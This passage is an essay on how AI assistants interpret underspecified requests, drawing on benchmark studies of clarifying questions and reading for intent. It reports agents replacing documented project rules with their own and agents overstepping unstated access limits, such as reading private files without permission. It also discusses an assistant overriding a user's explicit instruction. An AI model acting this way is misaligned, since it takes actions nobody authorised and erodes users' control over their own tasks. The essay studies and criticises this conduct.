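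Those models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, but somewhat newer ones behave similarly. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered fewer than 11% of the vague versions with a question. Larger models did not consistently do better, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to answer directly.

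Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions is a crude remedy. Adding such an instruction to Qwen3.5-27B raised the share of the vaguest requests it asked about from 2% to 47%, but it also asked about 43% of requests that were already complete. Training worked much better. After learning from sample conversations which questions had recovered useful information, the model asked about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The user in these tests was another AI model that cooperated fully. Real people give partial answers or change the subject, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

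### Asking about the right thing

Two benchmarks measure how asking questions affects a coding agent's results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had people remove or confuse three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but the task doesn't define "quick". The agent has to notice such gaps as it works, and can ask a simulated colleague questions.

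| Task | Model | Success without questions | Success with questions | Success with full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Freelance projects | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | close to 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Changes to existing software | Claude Opus 4.6 | close to 0% | 9% | 69% |

The last two rows, from HiL-Bench, count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Questions helped in every row, but never as much as full instructions. They helped the freelance projects more than the software changes, probably because the agents in SWE-Clar were told to clarify the important details first, and another model checked that the client's replies were accurate. Even so, the best model in that test, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 67 of the 100 projects.

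In HiL-Bench, the agents often failed to notice what was missing. On the software changes, Opus 4.6 resolved 35% of the gaps, and only 26% of its questions concerned a gap at all. Trinh and colleagues combine the two figures into one score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that asks fifty questions, 8% of them relevant, and resolves 80% of the gaps scores 14.5%. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, similarly treats one precise question as more useful than ten vague ones.

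When an agent asks a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks, almost as often as agents with full instructions. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through did so on 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use kept its value until about halfway. An agent preparing a report overnight should therefore ask what the report is for before starting, but can wait a little to ask which spreadsheet is current. When the models could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in about half of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

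Human freelancers seem to learn what they need earlier. In the client conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

### What questions do to the person answering

People may lose patience with an assistant that keeps asking questions, but one study suggests that better questions reduce the burden. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, had 76 people recreate pictures with an assistant's help. One version of the assistant was trained to ask about the details that would most improve the result. With that version, people got closer matches, answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine, although each question and answer was longer. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop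 once they feel they have communicated enough, so patience may depend on how useful the questions seem. Participants could look at the target picture throughout, though, whereas someone planning a kitchen might have no answer ready.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to consider an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant then saw one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated at the start. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they read each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, versus 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged, versus 39%.

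They were especially likely to miss a flaw in something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a flaw, compared with 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask whether the buyer wants a professional to install the lock, then recommend an installer who can't come within the required week. The question may have reassured people that the assistant had handled the installation. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, since the recommendations did follow people's answers. Still, a user who has just answered a question may need a reminder to check the result, which the assistant could provide by listing each stated requirement next to the part of the plan that meets it.

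### Strict with operators, lenient with users

A model could also adjust to the writer by reading some people's words more strictly than others'. An operator may have tested a system prompt on hundreds of sample requests, while a user may have typed a message in five seconds. If the manager's company has written "never move a client call without approval", the assistant would follow that instruction literally, but it would read the manager's request to "clear my Thursday afternoon" generously.

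The case for adjusting to the writer follows from the knowledge condition. In the earlier example of a report with several tables, the narrow reading was usually right for people who knew the model's habits and usually wrong for people who didn't. An operator who has tested a prompt is more likely to know those habits. Operators also need results they can reproduce, and unlike users, who are usually available to answer questions, they aren't there when a customer writes.

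But an operator's role is only a rough sign of expertise. Many companies never revise their instruction files, and a shop owner who sets up a chatbot in an afternoon may know less about models than the customers do. The model can't detect whether anyone tested the prompt. Operators could solve this by opening with a line such as "we have tested these instructions, so follow them exactly", much as engineers use the word MUST to mark strict requirements. Some would add the line without testing, but they would still have chosen the strict reading.

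Telling users apart is harder. An engineer may type as casually as anyone else, and a beginner may paste in a polished prompt from a website. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict from a description of a person how they like an assistant to behave, including when it should ask before acting. The model was right 46% of the time, compared with 45% by chance. The same person could also want different things at work and at home. Adding a memory of past conversations helped little. The best system learned some preferences but also applied them where they didn't belong. The people were simulated from characters in two television comedies, and the test concerned preferences rather than expertise. Even so, the results give little reason to think a model can judge a stranger's expertise from a few messages.

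If the model interprets requests according to who wrote them, the same words can also produce different results. Two colleagues could type the same request, and one could get an edited file while the other gets a question. Neither could learn much from the other's experience. The model could reduce the confusion by including a brief note on how it interpreted the request.

People might also misrepresent their expertise. A user could claim to be an IT administrator so that the assistant skips its warnings before deleting files, and a customer could write clumsily, hoping an airline's assistant will read a vague complaint as a valid refund claim. The best protection is to let writers' expertise affect only how the model interprets their words, not what they have permission to do. Someone who lies about being an expert then gets a reading that doesn't suit them and gains nothing else. Honest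 users have a good reason to describe themselves accurately, and Anthropic advises them to tell Claude how much experience they have with the problem and the code.

### When the model thinks it knows better

A model that reads for intent can override what someone said. If the manager writes "cancel all my Thursday meetings", the assistant might keep the client call because it predicts that she will regret cancelling it. Coding agents make mistakes of this kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 failed attempts at software and research tasks. In 25 of them, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.

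Their main results nevertheless favour reading for intent. In one example, an online shop's payments keep timing out and the owner asks for "a retry module to pay again". The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a literal agent would charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues tested eight leading models with instructions to treat the request as complete, and again with instructions to treat it as evidence of what the project needed. With the second set, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. The researchers designed the tasks to have a gap between request and need, which exaggerates the benefit for ordinary requests, but in a sample of 100 real coding sessions, 56% of the first instructions also left out something the work turned out to need.

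Having the agent write a plan first didn't help any of the three models tested this way complete more tasks, and two of them met fewer requirements. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. This is a reason for caution about plans that an agent makes for itself, but it is weaker evidence about plans that a user reviews.

The objection is much weaker if the assistant may use inference to fill gaps but not to contradict clear words. The manager wrote "all," so her instruction covers the client call. The assistant can point out that the call is hard to reschedule, but it should cancel the call if she still wants that.

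Reading for intent is also harder to predict. A literal reader's behaviour depends mostly on the words, while an assistant that infers intentions may act differently because of a calendar entry the manager has forgotten. Models are already unpredictable. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of a large set of incomplete instructions. The model with the highest average success rate succeeded at least once in 40% of cases, but all three times in only 11%. Some of that variation is ordinary unreliability unrelated to interpretation.

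However, literal reading is predictable mainly for people who expect it. A user who doesn't know that the model reads literally will be surprised when it converts one table and stops. That user can more easily predict a model that usually does the sensible thing. Operators have the stronger complaint, and reading their prompts more strictly would partly address it.

The most serious objection is that reading for intent can lead to actions nobody authorised. Huang and colleagues also tested instructions that left out the limits on what an agent could do or access. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but stayed within the unstated limits in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. The agents rarely asked for permission. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the share of fully successful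 runs to only about 3%.

This test is harsh because an agent can't be expected to follow a rule that nobody gave it. But users often leave out limits. Few would think to add "and don't read my colleagues' private files". Reading the instructions literally wouldn't reliably prevent the problem either, since they didn't mention the limits.

A better answer is for the model to interpret what people want generously and what they have permitted narrowly. From "Clear my Thursday afternoon," the assistant can reasonably infer that the manager wants the client call out of the way, but not that it may offer the client a discount as an apology. It should ask for confirmation before any irreversible step unless she has clearly approved that step, because reading a request too broadly does the most harm there.

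Confirmation works only if the model recognises which actions are irreversible. Deleting a calendar entry looks easy to undo, but the calendar may immediately email everyone invited. Confirmations also have to be rare, or people will approve them without reading, as users of Claude Code do. "Send this email to the client?" shown above the email's text is easier to judge than a general request to continue.

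### What users would still have to know

If models adjusted well, users could largely stop worrying about how a model reads lists or polite questions. They would still have to know the model's conventions for conversation, specifically how it behaves when it is unsure. The manager needs to know whether the assistant will ask before it emails a client, and whether it will take her silence as agreement with an assumption it has stated.

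They are easier to learn because people see them in use. Someone who gets a preview before the first email will expect one before the second. But users can't see when the model decides not to ask a question, so they can't easily tell whether it understood the request or missed a gap. Operators would still have to learn how the model reads their instructions, since they can't answer its questions during a customer's conversation.

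Adjustment can even make a change in the model's habits more dangerous, because people who rely on it write less carefully. Suppose the manager's assistant has always shown her its emails before sending them. She will type "clear my Thursday afternoon" without much thought, and if a new version sends the emails immediately, she may first hear about them from the client.
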